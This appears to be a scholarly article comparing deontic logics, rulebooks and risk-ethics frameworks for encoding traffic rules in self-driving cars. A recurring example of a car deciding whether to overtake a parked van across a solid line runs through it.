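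P([*car* cstit: ¬[*car* dstit: *waits*]] / *wants*)

By the definition of permission, the formula means only that a car that wants to change lanes is not obliged to deliberately make itself wait, though it can still choose to.

In 2020, the same rule was an obligation to refrain from such waiting, at least for a set number of steps. In the van scene, that obligation would leave only GO, because STOP and WAIT both keep the car out of the other lane until the oncoming driver has passed. This is an extreme case, since the rule was written for ordinary lane changes, but it shows that changing one operator can change which actions are allowed. The permission is closer to the original text, which criticises a duty to wait but does not impose a duty to push in.

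Even the permission can hold trivially. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested it on a model of a car joining a motorway, at a point where the car could only wait. The formula was true because a car without alternatives does not wait *deliberately*. In a modified model with more choices, they obtained the permission by changing the values so that refusing to yield became optimal, but the car then lost its obligation to avoid a collision at the next moment.

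### An accident between two other cars

Suppose the car chooses GO, the oncoming driver brakes hard, and a lorry hits her from behind. According to Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's proof, RSS allows a car to facilitate this kind of accident, because a car that is permitted to refrain from refraining from something is also permitted to do it.

The conclusion depends on how they encode the situation. They translate "facilitate" as "see to it that", which is doubtful, and they also have to establish that RSS permits the car to refrain from refraining. They infer this permission from the model's "star-shape calculations", in which a car considers each of its neighbours separately. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues introduce these calculations to keep the rules consistent and fast to compute. Each neighbour sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration, and the lowest limit satisfies them all. If a car also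 had to speed up whenever someone approached quickly from behind, that duty could conflict with the duty to brake for the car in front. None of this permits the car to cause accidents among others, and the RSS paper's stated goal is that the car should never be part of the cause of an accident.

The proof contains no operator for permission either. In DAU, whether the car may bring about the accident depends on the values of the histories, and RSS does not assign any. If the designer gives accidents between others a low enough value, DAU can produce an obligation to prevent them. The argument supports only the weaker claim that the pairwise rules do not explicitly ban provoking such an accident.

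Under RSS, the lorry driver is at fault for following too closely, and there would be no collision if everyone kept the required distances. But in the German motorway recordings more than a third of vehicles were too close to the one ahead, so a car that relies on the model will sometimes provoke accidents for which someone else is at fault under the model. The fifth rule does not solve this problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues formally define it as requiring a car to take evasive action if another fails to respond properly, but their definition concerns dangers to the car itself. Mobileye's web page *responsibility sensitive safety* gives the example of an object that suddenly appears in front of the car. The car must swerve into the next lane, even across a lane line, if it can do so without causing a different collision.

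### Obligations that persist

Unlike a temporal formula with a deadline, DAU can still require the car to return after the deadline has passed, because it recalculates obligations at each moment from the histories still possible.

Suppose a designer gives a value of 9 to staying behind the van. Crossing the line and returning at once is worth 6, returning one second later 5, returning two seconds later 4, and never returning 0. At first, the car ought not to cross. If it crosses anyway, the history worth 9 is no longer available, and the best remaining option is to return at once, so the car ought to do that. If it stays out for another second, the best remaining value is 5, so it still ought to return immediately. The 2020 paper has a similar example, in which a car pulls out from behind a slower one and so becomes obliged to return to its lane. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas stress that nobody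 has to write a separate rule for this obligation. The designer must still choose values that rank each return above any later one.

Without suitable values, an unmet obligation can disappear. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas show that in DAU, a car that ought to get past the van eventually, but has not ensured this yet, may no longer have that obligation at the next moment, even if it can still ensure it. For example, the car may have pulled out too early and could now be certain of getting past only by driving along the sidewalk. If dropping back behind the van for good has a higher value, the car is no longer obliged to get past.

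They prove several patterns by which obligations do pass from one moment to the next. Most of these assume that the car has acted optimally. For example, if the car ought to see to it that φ is true at the next moment, and it acts optimally, then at the next moment it ought to see to it that φ. But by then the car's action has already guaranteed φ, so φ is obligatory only in the sense that everything already settled is obligatory.

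Only one of the patterns covers a duty that the car has so far failed to meet. Suppose the car ought to be back in its lane now or one second from now. If it makes sure that it is not back now, but can still guarantee being back in a second, then at the next moment it ought to be back. This inference holds only in models that satisfy an extra condition: whenever the car has put off its return in this way and can still make it, every optimal action at the next moment guarantees the return. The values in the example meet this condition, but requiring it comes close to assuming the conclusion.

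DAU also has no built-in record of past breaches. Engineers often compute the value of a history from the values of its individual steps, as a long-run average or as a sum in which later steps count for less. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that the car's obligations then depend only on its present state. A car that has crossed the line and scraped the van can therefore be obliged to stop and report the damage only if its state includes a record of the collision.

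## Rules that conflict and rules with exceptions

A designer who assigns values to histories in DAU settles every conflict between norms in advance. If WAIT is worth more than STOP, the designer has already ranked keeping traffic moving above obeying the solid line. Traffic law has no such values, only separate rules, and two of them conflict in the van scene. One forbids the car to cross the solid line, and the other forbids it to obstruct traffic, which it does if it stays behind the van while a queue forms. A court might blame the van for the queue, but this example assumes that the ban on obstruction also covers a car that could drive round the van and doesn't.

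### From two obligations to every obligation

SDL cannot represent this clash. Let *c* again mean that the car crosses the line, and let *b* mean that it obstructs traffic. While the van is there, the car can avoid obstructing traffic only by crossing the line, so we treat ¬*b* → *c* as a law of the logic.

1. The two norms are O¬*c* and O¬*b*.
2. If something ought to be the case, then so ought whatever follows from it. O¬*b* therefore implies O*c*.
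3. If two things ought to be the case, then so ought their conjunction. O*c* and O¬*c* imply O(*c* ∧ ¬*c*).
4. A contradiction implies every statement, so (*c* ∧ ¬*c*) → *q* is a theorem for any *q*. By the principle in step 2, O*q* follows.

If *q* means "the car hits the pedestrian", it follows that the car ought to hit the pedestrian. Logicians call this result deontic explosion. SDL also has an axiom that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden, which makes O*c* and O¬*c* contradict each other directly. Dropping this axiom does not prevent the explosion, because the four steps never use it.

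Ava Thomas Wright's *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines* derives the explosion in the same way and reviews attempts to prevent it. Some logicians restrict step 3 to obligations that an agent can meet together. Others restrict step 2, so that an obligation to perform an action extends to the action's consequences only if the action is permitted. Both restrictions stop the explosion, but the car still has two conflicting obligations and no guidance on which to break. In paraconsistent logics, a contradiction does not imply everything, but most of these logics also lose some ordinary inferences. For example, if someone ought to fight in a war or do alternative service, and ought not to fight, it seems to follow that they ought to do alternative service. Most paraconsistent deontic logics cannot derive this.

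### Prima facie duties and the Deontic Machine

The philosopher W. D. Ross gave a different answer in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He held that there are several prima facie duties, such as keeping promises and not harming others, rather than a single supreme duty. Each holds unless a weightier one overrides it. On this view, the car has a prima facie duty to stay in its lane and another not to obstruct traffic. When these conflict, the car ought, all things considered, to fulfil the weightier one. Ross gave no general ranking of duties and thought that people have to judge each case.

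The Deontic Machine, which Piotr Kulicki and Robert Trypuz presented in *Judging Actions on the Basis of Prima Facie Duties*, combines Ross's theory with many-valued deontic logic. In this kind of logic every formula is still true or false, but each action has one of several deontic values: obligatory, neutral or forbidden. Kulicki and Trypuz had worked out the method of judgement in an earlier paper, in *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (2016), edited by Roy, Tamminga and Willer. It has three steps:

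1. List the actions that are available.
2. Find the value of each action under each norm separately.
3. Combine the values into one verdict with a fixed table.

Most of the table is uncontroversial. For example, an action that is forbidden under one norm and neutral under another is forbidden overall. The difficult entry is for an action that is obligatory under one norm and forbidden under another. Their example comes from Sophocles' play *Antigone*, in which the gods require Antigone to bury her brother and the king forbids it. They built three systems that differ on this entry, and *A Realistic View on Normative Conflicts* (Glavaničová and Pascucci, 2020) added a fourth.

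In the van scene, the norm about the line makes STOP obligatory, and the norm about obstruction forbids it. The reverse is true for WAIT and GO.

| Reading | Obligatory and forbidden combined | Verdict on the van scene |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Forbidden | STOP, WAIT and GO are all forbidden |
| Optimistic | Obligatory | All three are obligatory |
| Neutral | A fourth value, "both", which counts as neutral | All three are neutral |
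| Realistic | The value from the higher-ranked source, or "conflicting" if neither ranks higher | Depends on the ranking |

Kulicki and Trypuz explain the first three readings by what they imply about guilt. On the pessimistic reading, an agent in a dilemma does wrong whatever it does. On the optimistic reading, meeting one obligation is enough. On the neutral reading, the two norms cancel each other, and if anyone is responsible, it is whoever issued them. The neutral reading needs the fourth value because the order in which we combine norms should not matter. If obligatory and forbidden combined to give neutral, then two obligations and a prohibition would give neutral if we combined the obligations first, but obligatory if we started with one obligation and the prohibition.

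These readings may help a court judge a driver afterwards, but they are of little use to a planner. Suppose we add a norm against endangering the oncoming driver, which forbids GO and makes both STOP and WAIT obligatory. Each action already has at least one obligation and one prohibition, so the verdicts in the first three rows don't change. On the optimistic reading, GO is still obligatory because a single obligation outweighs any number of prohibitions.

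The realistic reading can separate the actions if somebody ranks the norms. Glavaničová and Pascucci rank sources of norms, such as the state and the gods. They note that this ranking cannot resolve a conflict within one source, and that resolving it requires revising the source or adding a rule about its norms. Both norms in the van scene may well come from the same traffic code, so an engineer would have to treat each norm as a separate source to rank them.

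Suppose the norm about obstruction ranks above the norm about the line. Combined, they make WAIT and GO obligatory and STOP forbidden. If we add the norm against endangering the driver without ranking it relative to the others, WAIT is obligatory, while STOP and GO are conflicting, which is sensible. If we rank it above the others, as most people would want, GO is forbidden but STOP and WAIT are both obligatory. The distinction between STOP and WAIT disappears because the highest-ranked source alone determines the combined value, even when that source is neutral. For example, if a constitution ranks above the traffic code and contains nothing about solid lines, the two combined are neutral about crossing them.

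Glavaničová and Pascucci defend the value "conflicting" with an example about self-driving cars. An engineer runs a driving program several times in the same scenario, and it sends the vehicle incompatible instructions. The engineer should first report the inconsistency, even with no idea how to resolve it. If the software recorded the action as neutral, nobody would have a reason to look for the fault.

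### Exceptions and stronger rules

The UK Highway Code resolves the clash in the van scene with an exception. A driver may cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if this is necessary and the road is clear. Defeasible deontic logic represents exceptions of this kind directly. A program in this logic consists of

- *facts*, such as "there is a solid line";
- *strict rules*, whose conclusions always hold;
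- *defeasible rules*, written with ⇒, whose conclusions hold unless something defeats them;
- *defeaters*, which can block a conclusion but never support one;
- a *superiority relation*, written >, which determines which of two rules is stronger.

To encode a traffic rule, an engineer picks out the basic statements in it, marks what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted, and puts the rest into if–then form. The ban and its exception become

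r1: *solidLine* ⇒ Forbidden(*cross*)

r2: *solidLine*, *stationaryVehicle*, *necessary*, *roadClear* ⇒ Permitted(*cross*)

r2 > r1

A rule applies when its conditions are met. The program accepts a conclusion if a rule that applies supports it and every rule that applies against it is overridden by a stronger one. At the start, the oncoming car is 150 m away, so *roadClear* is not among the facts. Only r1 applies, and it forbids crossing, which excludes GO. Once the oncoming car has passed, *roadClear* becomes a fact and r2 also applies. Because r2 is stronger, the program withdraws the prohibition and concludes that crossing is permitted. The car may therefore carry out WAIT. The engineer could get the same verdicts in classical logic by writing the exception into the conditions of r1, but would then have to rewrite r1 for each further exception.

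The logic is sceptical, which means that if two opposing rules apply and neither is stronger, it draws neither conclusion. This prevents deontic explosion, but it creates a danger for planners. Suppose that the norm about obstruction takes the form

r3: *laneBlocked* ⇒ Obligatory(*cross*)

and that nobody ranks r3 against r1. At the start of the scene both apply, so the program concludes neither that crossing is forbidden nor that it is obligatory. A planner that treats everything not forbidden as allowed would then accept GO. The engineer can prevent this by adding r1 > r3. In a code with hundreds of rules, however, someone has to find all such pairs. Defeasible deontic logic also has an operator for obligations that compensate for a breach, which it uses for contrary-to-duty obligations.

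*An Algebraic Approach for Action Based Default Reasoning* uses defaults for a similar purpose. In the deontic action logic on which it builds, only an impossible action is both permitted and forbidden. Suppose the ordinary rules permit overtaking on a stretch of road, but a roadworks sign forbids it. If an engineer enters both norms as premises, they imply that overtaking is impossible, which is false. If the permission is a default instead, the car withdraws the permission when it detects the sign.

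Defeasible deontic logic can represent real legislation, such as the Queensland overtaking rules. According to *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022), Bhuiyan modelled these rules in the logic and evaluated the model by simulating a number of overtaking scenarios. Such simulations can show whether the exceptions take effect where the encoder intended, but not whether any exceptions are missing, because the encoder would have to think of a missing case to simulate it.

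Legislators cannot foresee every case, so they often write exceptions in general terms. French law, as Morignot and Nashashibi quote it, requires vehicles to stay on the roadway "except in case of absolute emergency". The superiority relation ranks the emergency exception above the rule, but the car must still determine whether it is in an emergency.

Some exceptions are not written into the rules. A research project at the University of Hamburg plans separate methods for explicit exceptions, for implicit or open ones, and for breaking a rule out of necessity. The aim is for software to consider the purpose behind a rule, as lawyers do when they narrow a rule to the cases it was meant for or extend it by analogy. If the solid line is there to prevent head-on collisions where drivers cannot see far enough, that purpose gives the car no reason to stay behind the van once the car can see that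 the road is empty. The project warns that software may follow rules blindly if it ignores their purposes, or revise rules it should have followed if it misunderstands them. It also plans methods for choosing among these approaches. That choice may be the hardest part, because a car that may narrow any rule by its purpose can justify almost any action.

### Rulebooks

Defeasible logic classifies crossing into the other lane as forbidden or permitted, however long the car stays there. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues instead describe a method that measures how badly the car breaks each rule. They developed it at the self-driving car company nuTonomy, which used it on its cars.

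A *realization* is a complete outcome, including the movements of everyone in the scene. A *rule* is a function that assigns each realization a number, with zero for compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. A *rulebook* is a finite set of rules with a priority order that may leave some pairs unranked. A realization x is at least as good as y if, for every rule on which x does worse than y, there is a higher-priority rule on which x does better.

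How a rule scores violations matters when the car cannot comply. If a speed rule gives 1 for any speeding and 0 otherwise, a car that has to exceed the limit briefly has no reason to slow down again. If the rule measures the time spent above the limit, the car will keep that time short. For unavoidable collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. They do not treat any outcome as infeasible, because the car has to choose the least bad option even when all of them are terrible.

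Three rules are enough for the van scene. Suppose the van stays for an hour. Under WAIT, the car pulls out as soon as the oncoming car has passed, then drives the 50 m in the other lane at 15 km/h, which takes 12 s. It arrives about 15 s later than under GO.

| Outcome | Impact speed (m/s) | Time in the other lane (s) | Delay (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | 0 | 0 | 3,600 |
| WAIT | 0 | 12 | 15 |
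| GO, the oncoming driver brakes | 0 | 3.6 | 0 |
| GO, she does not brake | 27.8 | 3.2 | 0 |

Suppose the impact rule ranks above the other two, which are unranked relative to each other.

1. WAIT is better than GO without braking. It does worse on the lane rule and the delay rule, but better on the impact rule, which ranks above both.
2. STOP and WAIT are not comparable. They are equal on impact, STOP does better on the lane rule, WAIT does better on delay, and no higher rule decides between them.
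3. GO *with* braking is better than WAIT, because it is equal on impact and better on the other two rules.

The engineer can decide between STOP and WAIT by adding a priority. If the lane rule ranks above delay, STOP is better, and the car stays behind the van for the hour. If delay ranks higher, WAIT is better.

The third comparison is more worrying because it does not depend on how the engineer ranks those two rules. A rulebook ranks outcomes, but the car chooses actions, and the outcome of GO depends on what the oncoming driver does. If the planner predicts that she will brake, it therefore prefers GO. The obvious remedy is a fourth rule that measures how hard the car forces others to brake. GO would score about 1.5 m/s² on this rule, and WAIT would score zero.

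This rule has to rank above the lane rule and delay, or it will not change the result. But Censi and colleagues warn that adding a rule can overturn existing preferences. They prove that three operations preserve every strict preference of the original rulebook: ranking two unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank, and adding a new rule below all the others. They propose using these operations to develop an international rulebook into regional ones. The proof doesn't cover the braking rule, because that rule is meant to reverse a preference.

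Merging also addresses a weakness of strict priorities. If the lane rule ranks above delay, no delay, however long, can justify even a second in the other lane. If the two have equal rank, an engineer can replace them with a weighted sum, but someone has to choose the weight. WAIT then beats STOP as long as a second of delay counts at least 1/300 as much as a second in the other lane.

Censi and colleagues tested how a priority changes the choice between two collisions. They gave the planner of a Renault Zoe false input showing that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, and were moving towards it at 1 m/s. The Zoe was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed 12.9 m to stop and could not avoid a collision. When all collisions counted equally, the planner chose to swerve and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because this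 left more room to brake and reduced the impact speed. When avoiding collisions for which the Zoe was at fault took priority over avoiding others, the planner chose to stay in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way.

The second rulebook thus allowed a harder impact to avoid blame. Censi and colleagues state that this ranking fully captures the idea of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). That is true only if the rule about fault includes the distances and responses RSS uses to determine who is at fault, since the ranking does not supply them.

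*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) still uses rulebooks, and builds their priorities into a controller that has to work while the car is moving. It too allows violations, using slacks, which are variables that measure how far a trajectory may break a constraint.

### Wright's demand for consistent law

Wright thinks a logic of law should not work around conflicts. The argument starts from Immanuel Kant's philosophy of law. People who try to act ethically will still disagree about their rights, and nobody has the authority to impose a private judgement on the others. Only a legitimate public authority can settle the dispute, so its law generally takes priority over anyone's own ethical view. Laws that violate fundamental rights are an exception and create no duty to obey.

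Kant also claimed that obligations cannot conflict. Wright considers this false as a description of actual law. For example, one law may require drivers to stop at stop signs and another may forbid them to stop in front of military bases. If a local agency then puts up a stop sign in front of a base, drivers there cannot obey both laws. Wright therefore reads Kant's claim as a demand on lawmakers that the laws the state enforces should be consistent. A logic of law should therefore allow for conflicts, identify the consistent ways to resolve them, and require a decision.

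This objection applies to most of the methods above. The restricted deontic logics keep both obligations but avoid drawing further conclusions from them. Sceptical reasoning leaves the status of the action undefined. Wright finds this unacceptable because the state needs a ruling on what the law requires before it may enforce a rule against someone or decline to do so.

Wright's own proposal uses answer set programming, in which a solver lists every consistent set of conclusions that a program's rules support. Each legal rule includes the condition "unless this rule is qualified". Applied to the van scene, the program would work as follows:

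1. The solver finds three sets of conclusions. In one, the car ought to cross and the ban on crossing is qualified. In another, it ought not to cross and the ban on obstruction is qualified. In the last, both bans are qualified and nothing follows about crossing.
2. A further constraint requires a ruling, so the solver discards the set in which both bans are qualified.
3. Someone has to select one of the two remaining sets.
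4. Lawmakers or courts write the corresponding exception into the law, and from then on the solver finds only one set.

Wright illustrates the last step with a shooting in self-defence, which the rule against murder forbids and the rule on self-defence permits. Criminal law settled this conflict long ago, so Wright adds self-defence to the murder rule as an explicit exception, which leaves one answer. The Highway Code's exception for stationary vehicles would resolve the van's case in the same way. The method also has a practical advantage over simply ranking one rule above another, because each set shows which rule would need an exception.

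*Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* (2019) extends the approach to the trolley problem, in which every available action harms someone. It argues that designers should program duties of justice and leave out duties of virtue. When obligations conflict, it says, designers should revise or qualify them rather than let the machine violate one. Wright's thesis, *Rightful Machines*, adds that a car should not reflect the ethical preferences of any particular group.

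### Who decides, and whether anyone can decide in advance

Morignot and Nashashibi let the car decide to cross the continuous line once it has waited long enough and the opposite lane is clear. They admit that this breaks the law, strictly speaking, but point out that human drivers can make the same decision every day. In Wright's view, such a car replaces public law with its designers' private judgement. Morignot and Nashashibi would presumably reply that the law as written leaves the car stuck, and that its passengers cannot wait for a new law.

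Censi and colleagues say that, ideally, national regulations based on public discussion would set the priorities between conflicting rules. Developers would then rank whatever is still unranked until the order is complete. In the van example, the priority between the lane rule and the delay rule remained open, so a developer who completes the order decides whether the car obeys the solid line or goes round the van. Censi and colleagues also suggest learning some of the priorities from data, in which case the behaviour of the recorded drivers would partly determine the order. They would keep the safety rules at the top, so that learning could not affect them.

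Ross would doubt that anyone can complete such an order in advance, and the van scene gives him some support. If the lane rule ranks above delay, the car waits an hour to avoid spending 12 seconds in the other lane. If delay ranks above the lane rule, the car crosses solid lines to save half a second. Neither order gives the right result for every amount of delay and lane violation. The Highway Code avoids both results because its exception has conditions: the vehicle being passed must be stationary, crossing must be necessary, and the road must be clear. Ranking one whole rule above another cannot express such conditions, although an engineer can build them into how a rule measures violations.

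Writing conditions takes work too. A set of 25 rules contains 300 pairs, and each pair may need its own exceptions. In Wright's method, every combination of qualifications is a possible answer, and each rule that someone may qualify doubles the number of combinations. The solver discards inconsistent combinations, but people have to choose among the rest.

One argument for a fixed priority order is that a car sometimes has to act before anyone can give a ruling. It can wait behind the van, but at the stop sign in front of the military base it must either stop or drive on within seconds. Wright requires a selection but does not explain who makes it at that moment. A published order would at least let people predict the car's choice and object to it beforehand. If the software also records the action as "conflicting", the maker can report the case to the agency that put up the sign.

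## Good and bad outcomes, and how likely they are

A rulebook ranks GO above WAIT whenever the planner predicts that the oncoming driver will brake, however uncertain the prediction is. Whether the car should rely on that prediction depends on how likely she is to brake, how bad a collision would be, and who would be hurt. The ban on crossing the line contains none of this information. To express it, the language needs a probability for each outcome, a measure of how good or bad each outcome is, and a way to specify who bears each harm.

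### What a ranking leaves out

Suppose that the pedestrian may step into the road. A designer who cares about both injuries and delay might rank the three options as follows:

| What the others do | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver brakes, the pedestrian stays put | GO | WAIT | STOP |
| The driver brakes, the pedestrian steps out | STOP | WAIT | GO |
| The driver does not brake, the pedestrian stays put | WAIT | STOP | GO |
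| The driver does not brake, the pedestrian steps out | STOP | WAIT | GO |

STOP is better than WAIT only if the pedestrian steps out, and GO is better than the other two only in the first row. For any two options, each is better than the other in at least one row, so none dominates another. Dominance Act Utilitarianism (DAU) obliges a car to do only what all its undominated actions guarantee, so it does not oblige the car to avoid GO. The ranking of these four cases is already complete, so the logic needs the likelihood of each row rather than a more detailed ranking.

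Some decision rules don't use probabilities. The maximin rule, for example, picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Here it picks STOP, whose worst outcome is a long wait, and it would do the same at every van where somebody might conceivably step out. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) mentions the "freezing robot problem", which affects machines that accept no remaining risk of a collision. Anyone who wants the car to move has to accept some risk, and then needs to know how large that risk is.

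### Expected harm and the price of delay

The following numbers are invented, and the probabilities are much too high for real traffic. A head-on collision counts as a harm of 100, hitting the pedestrian at 50 km/h as 60, and hitting her at the low speed of WAIT as 5. GO has a 2% chance of a head-on collision and a 1% chance of hitting the pedestrian. WAIT has a 1% chance of hitting her. To get the expected harm of an option, we multiply each harm by its probability and add the results:

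- GO: 0.02 × 100 + 0.01 × 60 = 2.6
- WAIT: 0.01 × 5 = 0.05
- STOP: 0

If only harm counts, STOP is best and the car never passes the van. Delay therefore needs a cost too:

| Option | Expected harm | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GO | 2.6 | 0 | 2.6 |
| WAIT | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| STOP | 0 | 1 | 1 |

WAIT now has the lowest total. If the designer multiplies the penalty for delay by a weight w, the total is 0.05 + 0.1w for WAIT and w for STOP. WAIT is better than STOP only if w is greater than 0.05 / 0.9, or about 0.056. With a lower weight, the car stays behind the van until the van moves, because repeating the calculation gives the same result. GO becomes the best option only if w is above 25.5. The upper limit is about 460 times the lower one, so the designer has a lot of room for error in choosing w.

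Rough probabilities are also enough for this scene, though not for one in which the totals are close. Even if the oncoming driver were certain to brake, the danger to the pedestrian would give GO a total of 0.6, four times the total for WAIT. STOP would be better than WAIT only if the chance of hitting the pedestrian under WAIT rose from 1% to more than 18%.

Expected harm is only one way to combine harms with probabilities. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, compare a one-in-two chance that one person dies with a one-in-three chance that two people die. The expected number of deaths is 0.5 in the first case and 0.67 in the second, but the second is more likely to leave everyone alive. Krügel and Uhl point out that even utilitarianism, which judges actions by their overall consequences, allows several ways of evaluating such gambles.

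### Who bears the harm

An expected harm of 2.6 could fall entirely on the pedestrian or be spread over three people, and the total does not show which. Cars distribute expected harm even when no accident is imminent. Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, describe a car driving between a lorry and a cyclist. If it moves away from the lorry, its passengers are safer and the cyclist is in more danger. They also cite a 2014 Google patent on how a car might position itself in its lane to reduce its own exposure to risk.

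Their framework assigns each road user a risk R = p × H, where p is the probability of a collision and H is the harm to that person. Both depend on the trajectory that the car chooses. The 2022 planner estimates harm from how much a collision changes each party's speed:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the directions of travel. If each car in the van scene weighs 1,500 kg, a head-on collision with both cars travelling at 50 km/h changes each car's speed by 13.9 m/s. If a car hits the pedestrian, who weighs 75 kg, at 50 km/h, her speed changes by 13.2 m/s and the car's by only 0.7 m/s. At 15 km/h, her speed changes by 4.0 m/s.

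A statistical model fitted to US crash records converts these changes into a harm score between 0 and 1. It has separate versions for people in vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists, who have no protection. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately leave out personal characteristics such as age and sex.

The 2021 paper considers three principles for distributing risk:

- The *Bayes principle* minimises the sum of everyone's risks.
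- The *equality principle* minimises the differences between people's risks, added up over all pairs.
- The *maximin principle* minimises the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, regardless of its probability.

To apply them to the van scene, assume that a head-on collision harms the car's passenger and the oncoming driver equally, 50 each.

| Option | Passenger's risk | Oncoming driver's risk | Pedestrian's risk | Sum | Differences | Greatest harm |
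|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GO | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 60 |
| WAIT | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 5 |
| STOP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three principles rank STOP first and GO last in this scene, but each ranks options badly in others. If the car carried out GO closer to the pedestrian and raised her risk from 0.6 to 1, the differences would fall from 0.8 to 0. Under the equality principle this would be an improvement, although nobody is safer. Geisslinger and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the principle ranks the certain death of two people above an option where one is unharmed and the other has a 1% chance of a harm of 0.01.

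Under the maximin principle, halving the chance of hitting the pedestrian doesn't count as an improvement, because the greatest possible harm stays at 60. In another example, a car following this principle would inflict a certain harm of 0.99 on a whole group rather than expose one person to a 1% chance of a harm of 1. The Bayes principle avoids both mistakes, but a car following it will expose one person to a very high risk if that lowers the total risk.

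They therefore combine the principles in a weighted sum:

J = (w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M) γᵗ

Each J on the right is the cost under one principle. The factor γᵗ, with γ at most 1, gives less weight to dangers further in the future, because the car still has time to avoid them.

The paper tests the formula on the trolley problem, in which a vehicle must kill either one person or five. The sums of the risks are 1 and 5. The differences in risk between people add up to 5 in both cases, since each has five pairs of a victim and a survivor, and the greatest harm is 1 in both. The formula therefore favours killing one person whenever the Bayes principle has a positive weight. If the five would each suffer a harm of only 0.2, the sums would be equal, and the other two principles would favour hitting the five. Geisslinger and colleagues don't set the weights, but suggest combining surveys of what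 users consider right with legal and ethical principles such as human dignity.

### Planners that distribute risk

The 2022 planner generates many trajectories and calculates every road user's risk for each. It discards those that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, then picks the trajectory with the best combined score for risk, travel time and comfort from the rest. If every trajectory exceeds the maximum, it keeps them all and picks the one with the best score for risk alone. With a maximum of 0.5 per person in the van scene, the planner would discard GO and choose between STOP and WAIT.

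The planner also gives less weight to risks to people who are responsible for their own danger, such as a pedestrian who runs in front of the car because she knows it will stop. Geisslinger and colleagues concede that software will hardly be able to tell her from someone running for her life. As printed, their formula divides the sum of the risks by the number of road users, but not the reduction for responsibility. With three road users, a reduction of more than a third would therefore reward the car for endangering the person responsible. They say they want to prevent this, so the missing division is presumably a slip.

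Geisslinger and colleagues compared the ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimises only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignores risk, in 2,000 simulated scenarios. For each group of road users, they looked at the 100 highest risks. The car's own risk was about the same with the ethical planner as with the selfish one, while the risks to others were lower, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. The simulated collisions support this result less clearly, because the total harm to people outside the car was similar for both planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The evidence for a fairer distribution of risk comes mainly from the planner's own estimates. The simulated road users also followed fixed paths, so no oncoming driver could brake for an overtaking car.

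Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, apply the same three principles to a car that learns by trial and error. During training, the software maximises its rewards for speed, progress and smooth driving while keeping the expected ethical penalty below a limit. They trained it on 1,300 recorded traffic scenarios from the company Waymo and tested it on 75 others. With the strictest of three limits, the software exposed other road users to less risk than any of the alternatives they tested. A version that considered only its own risk was also safer for others than one trained without any penalty for risk, because avoiding a collision also protects the other party. However, the limit applies to the average over many drives, so a single drive can exceed it.

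In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) object that the 2022 planner calculates everyone's risk from the car's point of view. A car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot may know the manoeuvre is safe, while the other driver does not know where the car is going. They also report a criticism that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that these principles can directly oppose each other.

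One study used 683 simulated scenarios to compare planners that minimise the car's own risk, the risk to other road users, or the average of the two. Compared with minimising only the car's risk, minimising the average increased the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. Minimising only the others' risk had the worst overall result, because it put the car in so much danger. The planner that used the average drove more assertively when others could predict the car's movements well. In one scenario it merged into a narrow gap, but when the others were less certain about its movements, it slowed down and took a larger gap behind.

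Tolksdorf and colleagues set other road users' uncertainty about the automated car's motion by hand, since models of how road users predict that motion are still at an early stage. They also assume that these predictions centre on the car's planned path. In the van scene, the oncoming driver expects the car to stay in its lane, so the assumption is false under GO, and the calculation would understate the danger to her.

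### How people want risk distributed

Krügel and Uhl surveyed people in Germany online in December 2021. Each participant saw one of 29 traffic situations in which a self-driving car was travelling between two other road users. The participant then moved the car to the left or right in 99 steps. A collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved. The overall probability of a collision was lowest in the middle and rose steeply towards either side. The number of people in the neighbouring cars varied from one to five. Some situations included a cyclist on the right, and in some the participants had to imagine sitting in the self-driving car.

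On average, participants moved the self-driving car towards the vehicle with fewer people in it. If they had only wanted to avoid collisions, they would have left it in the middle. When the self-driving car was empty, its distance from the fuller car grew by 2.17 steps for each unit increase in the ratio of passengers, so participants gave a car with five people about nine steps more room than a car with one. When participants imagined themselves as passengers, the increase was 1.62 steps, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. They were thus willing to increase their own risk to protect a larger number of others.

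Participants gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one occupant when the two were on opposite sides, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.088). The cyclist's vulnerability can't explain a preference for cyclists, because every collision was fatal for everyone. Krügel and Uhl suggest that such a preference might be justified because cyclists endanger others less.

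Earlier research on unavoidable accidents found that people approve of cars that minimise the number of victims but would rather ride in one that protects its passengers above all else. To rule out a misunderstanding, Krügel and Uhl invited 108 participants back and asked where a passenger's own risk was lowest. Of these, 92% correctly answered that it was in the middle.

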